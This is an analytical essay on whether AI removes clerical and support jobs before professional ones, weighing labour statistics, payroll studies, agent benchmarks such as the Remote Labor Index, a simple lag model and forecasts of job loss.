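Executives have also expected AI to cut jobs faster than it has. In a McKinsey survey about a year ago, 32 percent of respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within twelve months. In this year's survey, 14 percent said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

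### The turn in clerical jobs

Levanon's analysis is the best evidence that the job market for clerical workers has recently worsened. It uses the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 1.1 million workplaces that records occupations from employers' payrolls.

Raw job counts can mislead, because a receptionist at a failing newspaper may lose the job for reasons that have nothing to do with reception work. Levanon therefore separates the growth of each occupation from the growth of the industries that employ it:

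$$\Delta \ln E_{oi} = \alpha_i + \beta_o + \varepsilon_{oi}$$

Here $E_{oi}$ is the number of people in occupation $o$ in industry $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the growth common to everybody in the industry, $\beta_o$ is the growth specific to the occupation, and $\varepsilon_{oi}$ is the remainder. Suppose hospital employment grows by 3 percent a year but the number of hospital receptionists grows by 1 percent. Law office employment grows by 1 percent, but the number of receptionists there falls by 3 percent. Receptionist growth is then 2 points below total employment growth in hospitals and 4 points below it in law offices. If the two industries employ equal numbers of receptionists, $\beta$ for receptionists is about −3.

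Levanon compares 2015–19 with 2023–25 and leaves out the pandemic years in between. These are some of the results, in percent a year:

| Occupation | 2015–19 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Supervisors of office staff | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Secretaries | −2.5 | +0.9 |
| Human resources specialists | +6.6 | +1.6 |
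| Lawyers | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Engineers | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Life scientists | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| Operations managers | +4.7 | +5.5 |

The average job scores zero, so an occupation with a negative figure did worse than other jobs in the same industries but did not necessarily shrink. The distinction hardly matters for clerical work as a whole, which declined 5.0 percent a year before adjustment and 4.8 percent after.

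Clerical jobs as a group have been declining for forty years, but several of these occupations were still growing before the pandemic. Customer service jobs were growing relative to other jobs in 2019, so their later decline cannot be a late stage of the one that affected typists. Levanon thinks supervisor jobs declined because there were fewer clerks to supervise. This is a small example of a decline in lower-paid jobs spreading to better-paid ones, in this case almost immediately.

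Employment growth in professional and managerial jobs mostly sped up over the same period. The figures therefore broadly support the claim that support roles are automated before core roles, when measured by headcount, since the number of clerks is falling while the numbers of lawyers, engineers and managers are growing.

The match is poorer for individual occupations. Customer service representatives, like bank tellers, deal with the public and mostly do not assist a professional. Outside office work, Levanon found the largest losses among wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, who also do not support a profession and have lost business to online purchasing portals. Secretaries, the clearest support role in the table, were one of the few clerical occupations that improved. Levanon's after-the-fact explanation is that computers had already taken over the secretarial tasks that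 could be written down as rules, and that the remaining secretaries mostly coordinate and use judgment.

Even the secretaries' improvement is uncertain. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that the number of secretaries outside medicine, law and executive offices fell by 31,030, or 1.8 percent, in the year to May 2025. Both figures can be right, since Levanon's is relative to the growth of each industry, covers a longer period and may include medical secretaries, whose numbers were rising. "Improving" probably means that secretaries' employment stopped falling relative to that of their colleagues, not that offices started hiring them again.

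The Daily Herald's figures also cover 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the Bureau had flagged in 2024 as exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. Excluding medical secretaries, it fell by 1.6 percent for the second year in a row. Of the 18, credit authorizers, checkers and clerks had lost the largest share of their jobs since May 2022, at 26.2 percent. Sales engineers, a non-clerical occupation that requires technical training, had lost 13.2 percent.

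### Do exposure scores predict job losses?

Levanon used the same figures to test the task-exposure scores. If exposure led to job losses within a few years, the correlation between an occupation's growth and its exposure should be clearly negative. Across 29 groups of white-collar occupations, it was +0.28 for Felten's 2021 index and +0.05 for the 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues.

With only 29 groups, a correlation smaller than about 0.37 could plausibly be due to chance. Both correlations are smaller than that, so the data do not show that exposed occupations grow faster. They do make a strong negative correlation unlikely, so neither score can be used to rank who loses jobs first.

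Levanon gives two possible reasons. The scores may not distinguish AI that replaces a worker from AI that helps one, or they may rank occupations wrongly because they ignore accountability. Levanon argues that in either case, economists who find no link between exposure and employment may have shown only that the measure is bad. That is a fair warning, but it can be overused. If exposed jobs do not shrink, the score may be faulty, or AI may not yet have removed many jobs.

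### How far to trust the clerical figures

Levanon's method works only for occupations spread across several industries, which account for about 46 percent of employment. It excludes most jobs in healthcare and education, including many of the medical support jobs that the Bureau expects to grow. The industry adjustment also hides any effect that AI has on a whole industry. If AI cut every job in insurance by 10 percent, each occupation would appear to have kept pace with the rest of the industry.

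Pandemic hiring is a more serious problem. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* lists it as one likely reason office employers have been shedding jobs. Suppose a company had 100 clerks in 2019, 120 in 2022 and 110 in 2025. Over the six years, its number of clerks grew by an average of about 1.6 percent a year. A comparison that leaves out 2020 to 2022 would miss the increase and show the later cuts as a new decline.

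Levanon answers that there is no reason for a general correction to fall hardest on the more codifiable jobs within a field, such as testers among software workers. This is partly convincing, but companies may have over-hired most in the jobs that are quickest to fill, including customer service. The employment counts are better evidence against the over-hiring explanation. The Bureau recorded about 2.9 million customer service representatives in May 2019 and about 2.6 million in May 2025, after a loss of 130,180 in the final year. A correction of over-hiring would have stopped near the 2019 level.

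Something other than the pandemic therefore removed several hundred thousand of these jobs, but it may not have been generative AI. Levanon says several of the clearest declines began before large language models arrived, and describes AI as speeding up automation that was already under way. Moving work to cheaper countries would look the same in the data. Levanon also considers the estimates a minimum, because the survey pools three years of data and contains little from 2025 and nothing from 2026, when companies adopted AI fastest.

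### Young workers in exposed jobs

A second body of evidence points to beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026 version) uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for American employers. It covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by the 2023 exposure scores and compares employment by age.

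Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. This shortfall has grown from 15 percent in July 2025.

Older workers had no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups. Total employment rose by about 6 percent across the sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

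This also explains why the exposure scores seem to predict employment changes here but not in Levanon's test. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so even large job losses among them barely change an occupation's total. Among everyone else, the scores predict little in either study.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022 in the most exposed jobs, at least as much as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly differed by exposure, either for people who kept their jobs or for new hires.

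Employment growth also varied with how people used AI. Using Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automating use, where AI does the task in the worker's place, from complementary use, where it helps the worker do it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional automating use. The difference was about 4 points for workers in their late twenties and close to zero for those over 40. Complementary use was associated with growth about 2 points faster among workers aged 41 to 49. The Daily Herald reports that Goldman Sachs economists found a similar split in job openings, which fell furthest where AI substitutes for workers.

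### Juniors first, or support first?

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is good evidence that beginners lose out before anybody else, but it sorts people by age, not by role. A 24-year-old programmer, who is a junior professional or close to it, and a 24-year-old receptionist, who is a clerk, both count as young workers in exposed jobs. The occupations where young workers lost ground include both software development, which is professional work, and customer service, which is clerical.

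In law and medicine, workers aged 22 to 25 are almost all support staff, such as paralegals and medical assistants, because American lawyers usually qualify at about 25 and doctors later. First-year associates are mostly aged 26 to 30. In that age group, employment grew about 5 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, a difference small enough to be chance. A study of payrolls by age therefore cannot show that associates were affected before paralegals.

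If support jobs were being automated first, employment should also fall among experienced support workers. Exposed workers over 35 did as well as any other group, but the exposed groups include both clerks and professionals, so growth among older professionals could hide a fall among older clerks. For example, if an exposed group has 50 clerks and 50 managers, all over 35, and the clerks decline by 8 percent while the managers grow by 8 percent, the total stays at 100. Judging by Levanon's figures, something like this seems to have happened.

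One result in the payroll study does fit the idea that support roles are automated before core roles. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a college degree, which include most clerical jobs, the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations appears among workers up to age 30. Experience seems to protect these workers less than it protects graduates.

Age also distorts the comparison between hiring and headcount. About nine in ten of the people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had aged out of that group by June 2026, so the number of young workers mostly reflects recent hiring. More than half of the people aged 41 to 49 in 2022 were still in their age group, many of them in the jobs they already had. A slowdown in hiring will therefore reduce the number of young workers within three or four years, but the number of middle-aged workers much later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues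 recognise the problem, but reply that hiring of exposed young workers fell below the rate needed to replace those who left, which was not true of other workers, and that the same gap appears in jobs that need no degree.

Employers may also be filling entry-level jobs with older people. PwC's American chief AI officer told *Fortune* that employers are changing what they ask for in such roles (Lichtenberg 2026, *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*). If a firm now wants three years' experience for a job it used to give to a graduate, the payroll data show fewer 22-year-olds employed even though the job still exists.

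### Schooling, the pandemic and the national surveys

The largest weakness in the finding about young workers is that education may explain part of it. Young workers' employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. In a second version of the sample, it fell from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance.

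The smaller number is closer to the truth if graduates are struggling because the pandemic left them less well prepared. The larger number is closer if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, because adjusting for education then removes part of AI's own effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right, but schooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because exposed jobs with few graduates also lost young workers.

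The two groups of occupations were also moving apart before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs boomed early in the pandemic, when office workers could work from home, and by mid-2020 young workers in them had gained about 13 points on the rest. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 returned the gap to its 2018–19 level by late 2022. The other 17 came after that and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

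Interest rates are a weaker alternative explanation, because controlling for them hardly changed the estimates. Excluding technology firms also made little difference. Researchers still disagree about the role of remote work. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, find that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and entry-level hiring, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the link holds in payroll data.

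Government surveys show a much smaller effect overall. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the ADP data and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. Within professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ on education, health and public administration, where the Census survey shows exposed young workers doing better than others. The finding that exposed young workers have done worse is therefore fairly secure for law firms, accountants and software companies, but doubtful for hospitals.

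The size of the effect within individual firms is also uncertain. The 2025 version of the paper led with a 16 percent decline after adjusting for shocks to each firm. The 2026 version leads with the simpler comparison and reports that the firm-level estimates are more sensitive to how the data are processed.

### Firms that adopt AI

An exposure score measures what AI could do, so comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a better test. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) makes this comparison using American résumés and job advertisements covering about 285,000 firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopting firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Slower hiring accounted for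 most of the fall.

This fits the payroll study, but firms that advertise for AI specialists are a small minority and may have been reorganising anyway. A firm that uses AI heavily without advertising for them would count as a non-adopter.

Differences between states are consistent with this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell most in the states that use it most, by about 19 percent, and least in the states that use it least. States with heavy use probably also have more technology companies, so the pattern could have other causes.

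In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues used online résumés to compare large firms in the United States and the European Union from 2021 to 2025. Early-career employment declined after 2022 in both places, and more so in occupations exposed to AI. After they allowed for shocks to each firm, the declines were similar in size in the two places. In Europe the losses were tied more closely to entry-level positions, while in the United States they were concentrated in large, highly exposed occupations. The European pattern looks more like junior professionals being affected first, while the American one leaves more room for support roles being affected first. But "entry level" describes a job's rank, so it covers entry-level clerks as well as trainee accountants.

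Evidence from other countries is mixed. Bagnoli and colleagues cite British research finding that firms cut junior positions by hiring less, and Finnish records showing that exposed and unexposed occupations hardly differed in the two years after ChatGPT's release. *Sweden's White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* (Farrahi and Enfeldt, 2026) reports that registered unemployment in Sweden has risen by 45 percent in white-collar occupations since November 2022 and fallen by 6 percent in blue-collar ones. Among white-collar occupations, it rose by 47 percent in the most exposed quarter and by 10 percent in moderately exposed ones. This is one of the few cases in which exposure predicts worse outcomes for workers of all ages. Farrahi and Enfeldt stress that Sweden was also in a downturn with high interest rates. The figures also do not separate professionals from their assistants.

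### Studies that find little change

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, legal professionals and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent. Workers saved only about 3 percent of their time.

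Savings that small would give employers little reason to cut clerks or lawyers. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI mostly answered questions, and an agent that completes a whole task could save far more. Studying people who already have jobs is also a poor way to detect firms' decisions not to hire beginners.

Gimbel and colleagues (2025), at the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, measured how fast the mix of American occupations was changing by calculating the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix. The mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when offices adopted the internet, and some of the change had started before the release. They found no sign that AI had disrupted the labour market as a whole.

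This measure would detect a collapse in clerical work but could completely miss a loss of juniors. If every law firm replaced half of its first-year associates with experienced lawyers, the number of lawyers and the mix of occupations would stay the same. The measure also changes little when the affected occupation is small, as most support roles are. If all the country's paralegals lost their jobs and became sales assistants, only about 0.2 percent of workers would have changed occupation.

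### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimates how many white-collar jobs were never created in the United States. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report extends the growth of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 up to the present. On that path the country would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

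About 700,000 of the 1.5 million is an actual fall since April 2023, and the rest is growth expected from the trend that did not occur. If white-collar growth had slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, for any reason, the whole gap would disappear. An ageing population and lower immigration could slow it, and *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes an economist who gives both as reasons why the country now needs fewer new jobs. But a shortage of workers should have held back other employers too, and the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023.

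Staff in finance, information, and professional and business services are disproportionately well-paid, college-educated office workers. Axios reports that these industries gained an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have lost 19,000 a month since. They have rarely lost jobs outside a recession, and the country is not in one. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Burning Glass and RAISE US accept that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

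Total white-collar employment covers clerks, associates and partners alike, so it cannot show which group was affected first. In industries that use AI widely, according to the report, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026. If that average were 20 percent, the share would have been between 18.4 and 19.4 percent, a modest fall. In the economy as a whole, the share barely changed.

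The studies disagree about the order partly because they group workers differently. Those that group by occupation tend to find that employment falls first among clerks, while those that group by age or rank tend to find that it falls first among beginners. Bagnoli and colleagues group by both, and find that employment changed differently at different ranks within the same occupation. Properly testing whether support roles are automated before core roles would require that breakdown for a support role and its core role, such as paralegals and lawyers.

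| Study | Order it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Levanon | Support first for clerks, but not for secretaries | Covers 46 percent of employment and skips the pandemic hiring boom |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Juniors first, and support first in part | Gap halves after allowing for education and is much smaller in a national survey |
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | Juniors first | Firms that advertise for AI specialists are unusual |
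| Bagnoli and colleagues | Juniors first | Large firms only, and "entry level" includes clerks |
| MIT report, in Axios | Outsourced support first | Little evidence on how many jobs were lost |
| Farrahi and Enfeldt | White-collar before blue-collar | A downturn at the same time, with support and core roles mixed |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | None, as effects were close to zero | Surveys end in 2024, before AI agents were common |
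| Yale Budget Lab | None, as the mix of jobs changed little | Cannot detect a loss of juniors within an occupation |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | Juniors first, weakly | Depends on extending a trend from before 2020 |

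## What the pattern implies for forecasts of job loss

Recent job losses among clerks are an early warning for lawyers and engineers only if automation that starts with support roles later reaches core roles. So far, falling support employment has been a poor predictor of core job losses, because core jobs have often kept growing. But if AI keeps improving at its present speed, core jobs could come under pressure much sooner after support jobs than they did in the past.

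### How often the warning is false

Forecasters who use falling support employment to predict core job losses can be misled. They may predict losses that never come, as when offices lost their typists and went on hiring managers. Core jobs can also fall without an earlier fall in support jobs, as happened to translators, who had no assistants to lose.

Job losses in support roles have usually not been followed by losses in core roles. Secretaries, drafters, bookkeeping clerks, legal secretaries and medical transcriptionists all lost jobs while the professionals they assisted gained them. Graphic designers, who lost jobs thirty years or more after typesetters did, are the main exception.

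A fall in support jobs is weak evidence that core jobs will follow, because support jobs fall in most professions. Suppose 30 of every 100 professions will lose core jobs in the next ten years. Support jobs fall beforehand in 90 percent of those 30, which gives 27 true warnings. They also fall in 80 percent of the other 70, which gives 56 false ones. A forecaster who sees support jobs fall in a profession should therefore raise the estimated chance of core losses only from 30 percent to about 33 percent.

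A better sign would be rare in professions that are safe. For example, clients might start to accept finished legal opinions that no lawyer had worked on. If a change like this happened in 60 percent of the declining professions and 10 percent of the others, seeing it would raise the chance of decline from 30 percent to 72 percent.

### A simple model of the lag

A simple model splits the lag between support and core job losses into two parts:

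$$\text{lag} = \frac{G}{v} + D$$

Here $G$ is the gap in ability between AI that can replace support work and AI that can replace core work, and $v$ is the speed at which AI improves. $D$ is the institutional delay, meaning how much longer licensing bodies, courts, insurers and clients take to accept AI in the core role than in the support role.

Suppose employers can cut support staff once AI scores 40 on a 100-point scale of ability, and core staff once it scores 80. The gap is 40 points. With an institutional delay of three years, the lag depends on the speed of progress as follows:

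| Progress per year | Years to close the gap | Institutional delay | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40 | 3 | 43 years |
| 10 points | 4 | 3 | 7 years |
| 40 points | 1 | 3 | 4 years |
| 80 points | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 years |

The top row is roughly the case of typists and managers, since word processors hardly got any better at a manager's work.

Past lags can therefore mislead forecasters when progress is fast. If support jobs start to fall in 2026, a forecaster who expects a seven-year lag will predict that core jobs start to fall in 2033. But if AI now improves by 40 points a year, core jobs will start to fall in 2030.

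Institutions also matter more as AI speeds up. The delay accounts for three of the seven years at 10 points a year, and three of the four at 40 points a year. Doubling the speed to 80 points a year would bring the core losses forward by only six months, while changing the rules to cut the delay from three years to one would bring them forward by two years.

Rules can cause support jobs to be lost first even when AI becomes able to do the core work first. If AI can do the core job two years before it can do the support job, but institutions delay its use by three years in the core job only, core jobs will fall a year after support jobs.

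The model leaves out demand, so core jobs may keep growing after the date it gives. The 100-point scale is also invented, since nobody has measured $G$ for paralegals and lawyers or for any other pair. The evidence on speed is much better.

### The speed of progress on paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

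In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5 percent, or six projects. By the summer of 2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. That is a rise of almost 39 points in 13 months, or about 36 a year, close to the fast case in the model.

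Some of that rise came from better test conditions. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the first agents had an hour per project and little of the software the work needed. By the summer, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their drafts. AI's own ability therefore probably improved by less than 36 points a year, though even 18 points a year would close a 40-point gap in a little over two years.

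Small changes in the score can also make a large difference to a client. In the summer tests, each attempt by the best model cost up to $150. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, that is as much as $950 for every project a client would accept, while a freelancer's project cost $633 on average. At 41.3 percent and the same budget, the cost would fall to $363, which is below the freelancers' average but above their median of $200. The client must also pay someone to check which attempts succeeded.

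AI is not yet good at checking work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models' work until it agreed with human judges. It then accepted 17.9 percent of the work of a newer model, GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent. A firm that relied on this judge would have passed nearly three times as much work as it should have. This is a good reason to expect some delay before core jobs disappear, even where no licence is required, although a newer judge may do better.

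The index is weak evidence about a profession's support and core roles, because none of its projects includes both, such as a paralegal and a lawyer. It also leaves out work that involves talking to other people, which is a large part of most core jobs. Brand and Burnham note that each project is self-contained and comes with everything the worker needs, and argue that high scores would lead people to delegate more work to AI without automating whole occupations. Freelancers are still finding work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork published in November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, though those projects could grow while others disappear.

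### Whether the gap follows rank

On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate did not fall as the time a professional needed went up. AI could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but it still failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. The lag model assumes that core work is harder for AI than support work, so we might instead have expected AI to do short, simple projects first and long ones later.

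How easily work can be checked seems to matter more than whether it is core or support work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a person years, as long as the tasks are easy to verify and need few new ideas. If the AI has to succeed nine times out of ten, it can handle only tasks that would take a person hours or days. A large programming job that a company would give to its senior engineers may therefore be more exposed to automation than a small clerical job in which nobody notices mistakes until a customer complains.

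In that case $G$ is small or negative in some professions, and a forecaster could not tell which ones from the ranks of the two jobs.

There is some evidence of a gap that does follow rank. Epoch AI, a research group, has tried to automate its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models earned about 65 percent of the marks. A month later Claude Fable 5.2 earned about 82 percent. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Two models met the standard for a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. A contractor is the nearest thing to a support role in these tests, so this result slightly favours the view that support roles are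 automated first.

The results also show how a job can remain even when an AI's average score is high. If the AI does 82 percent of what a good research plan needs, an employee still has to find and fix the other 18 percent.

### The order on fast and slow timelines

Forecasters disagree widely about how long AI will take to match the best professionals. The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

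Their main evidence is that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They think faster research will produce better AI, which will speed up research further.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this loop will run for long. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil argued that there is too little evidence that AI can keep making large gains with a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance that such a loop will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation.

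Erdil's timeline is long enough for support jobs to be visibly lost before core jobs. In the lag model, a 40-point gap and progress of 4 points a year give a lag of 13 years, so if support jobs were lost in 2026, core jobs would follow in 2039. Demand would also have time to grow and professions would have time to find new tasks, so the core jobs might not be lost even then. Full automation presumably includes physical work, so desk jobs could be lost much earlier. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at about human speed next year, which would start to weaken the protection that manual work has given to support roles such as medical assistants.

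On the AI Futures timeline, AI learns to do support and core work at almost the same time. Any remaining lag in job losses comes from institutions and from faster turnover among support staff. Official figures could therefore show support jobs falling first even if AI became able to do both kinds of work in the same year.

AI research is one core role that would be automated early. Researchers don't need a licence, and the companies that employ them build the AI, use it and judge the results, so there is almost no institutional delay. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could replace some of the best-paid professionals in the world while most offices still have receptionists.

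Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). But he rejects the idea that today's models can automate all white-collar work, because they lack basic abilities to learn (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). A new paralegal and a new associate both spend their first months learning how the firm works. If AI is held back by its inability to learn on the job, it might replace few paralegals or associates for some years and then many of both at once.

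Forecasts that expect automation soon have changed a lot this year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had moved his median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought one was likely in 2027. Part of this shift is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, since even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, progress this fast by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

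The group has also graded its earlier work. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75 percent. If the new dates overestimate the pace by the same amount, a one-year wait would become 16 to 18 months. That would hardly affect the order of job losses, because a three-year institutional delay would still be longer.

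### Forecasts with dates

The official US projection is much more modest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 752,100 fewer office and administrative support jobs in 2035 than in 2025, a fall of 4.0 percent. A year earlier, it projected a loss of 761,900 jobs, or 3.9 percent, between 2024 and 2034. The projection barely changed in a year when the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold.

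The two sets of percentages do imply a fall in the number of office support jobs, from about 19.5 million in 2024 to about 18.8 million in 2025. Because of rounding, the fall could be anything from about 250,000 to 1.2 million, but the middle of that range is roughly the loss that the Bureau expects over the next decade. Similarly, customer service representatives lost about 130,000 jobs in the year to May 2025, close to the loss of 141,800 that TechInformed reports is projected over ten years.

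The Bureau assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections cannot show mass unemployment, whatever effect AI has. If AI raised productivity by the same percentage in every industry, the projected number of jobs would not change, because the Bureau would assume that output had grown to match.

The projections are therefore more useful for forecasting the mix of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects management jobs to grow by 6.2 percent and business and financial jobs by 5.5 percent by 2035. The number of office support workers per manager would then fall by about 10 percent in ten years. The projections show support jobs declining first, with no sign that core jobs will follow.

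Levanon expects faster and less orderly job loss. In Levanon's data, clerical employment fell by about 5 percent a year in 2023–25. Ten years at that rate, which Levanon doesn't project, would remove 40 percent of the jobs, or about 7.5 million, ten times the official figure. Levanon expects the decline to deepen in each year's federal data and to spread into paraprofessional and procedural work, including paralegals and junior analysts. The number of human resources specialists and insurance underwriters, which has nearly stopped growing, should start to fall.

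The most testable part of Levanon's forecast concerns claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators. Employment in all three occupations is growing or roughly flat, and Levanon expects it to start falling within two to three years. None of the three is mainly a support role. A claims adjuster, for example, makes the central judgment in handling a claim, which is how much the insurer should pay. Levanon expects decline to spread from one codifiable job to another. If all three occupations shrink while the number of paralegals holds up, that will be evidence that codifiable jobs are automated first, whether or not they are support roles.

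Leicht's policy essay *AI & Jobs* suggests that low job losses over the next few years would be weak evidence about later losses. Leicht expects automation to come in two phases. In the first, AI is better than people at some tasks, but people still manage it and do the rest. Cheaper services bring in more customers, and work that still needs people becomes relatively more expensive, so it pays better. Some workers lose their jobs, but most of them find others.

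The second phase starts when AI is autonomous enough to leave people nothing to do in the fields where it works well, and general enough that displaced workers have few other fields to move to. After that, people keep their jobs only where it is still worth using them instead of AI. Keeping a job gets harder as computing becomes cheaper, because wages can fall only so far.

Leicht guesses that about five years will separate the phases, because much professional work is hard to turn into training exercises for AI and AI still deals poorly with the physical world. The lag model also gives five years if the gap is 40 points, AI progresses by 20 points a year and the delay is three years. With the Remote Labor Index's rate of 36 points a year, the model gives about four years.

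If Leicht is right, optimists and pessimists should both expect support jobs to fall and core jobs to grow at first. More lawyers in 2027 would then fit both Leicht's view and the official projection. To tell the two apart, a forecaster needs evidence on the thresholds, such as whether clients accept work with no professional involved and whether displaced clerks can still find other jobs.

### Signs that would change the forecast

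Several official counts over the next few years could raise or lower confidence in the sequencing claim:

| Sign | Figures due | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office support jobs, May 2025 to May 2026 | Spring 2027 | Down 3% or more | Down less than 1% |
| Paralegals and lawyers, 2025 to 2028 | 2029 | Paralegals down 10%, lawyers level or up | Paralegals growing as fast as lawyers, or lawyers falling first |
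| Software testers and developers, 2025 to 2028 | 2029 | Testers down 10%, developers up | Developers down as much as testers |
| Share of the law graduates of 2028 hired by firms with over 500 lawyers | 2029 | 18% or more | Below 14% |
| Claims adjusters, benefits specialists and cost estimators, 2025 to 2028 | 2029 | All three down, and paralegals down more | All three down, and paralegals up |
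| Lawyers, accountants and engineers, 2025 to 2032 | 2033 | At least one in lasting decline after its support role | All three still growing |

Comparing paralegals with lawyers is the best single test. It needs a large threshold and a period of several years, because the official count of paralegals rose by almost 8 percent in 2025, probably for statistical reasons. The 3 percent threshold for office support is between the official projection of about 0.4 percent a year and Levanon's 5 percent.

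Large firms hired about 18 percent of 2025 law graduates. If they hire a much smaller share of the class of 2028 while paralegals keep their jobs, jobs for junior lawyers will have declined before jobs for support staff.

The last row tests the lag version in 2032, seven years after the latest counts, because seven years is the lag in the model's slow case. If the numbers of lawyers, accountants and engineers are all still growing then, both the slow case and the fast case will have been wrong about these professions.

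Forecasts of how fast jobs will be lost need a separate test. If the best score on the Remote Labor Index passes 80 percent by the end of 2027, forecasters should stop relying on the lags seen with typewriters and cash machines and look at licensing rules and liability instead. If the score stalls near 50 percent, the model's slower scenarios become more likely.

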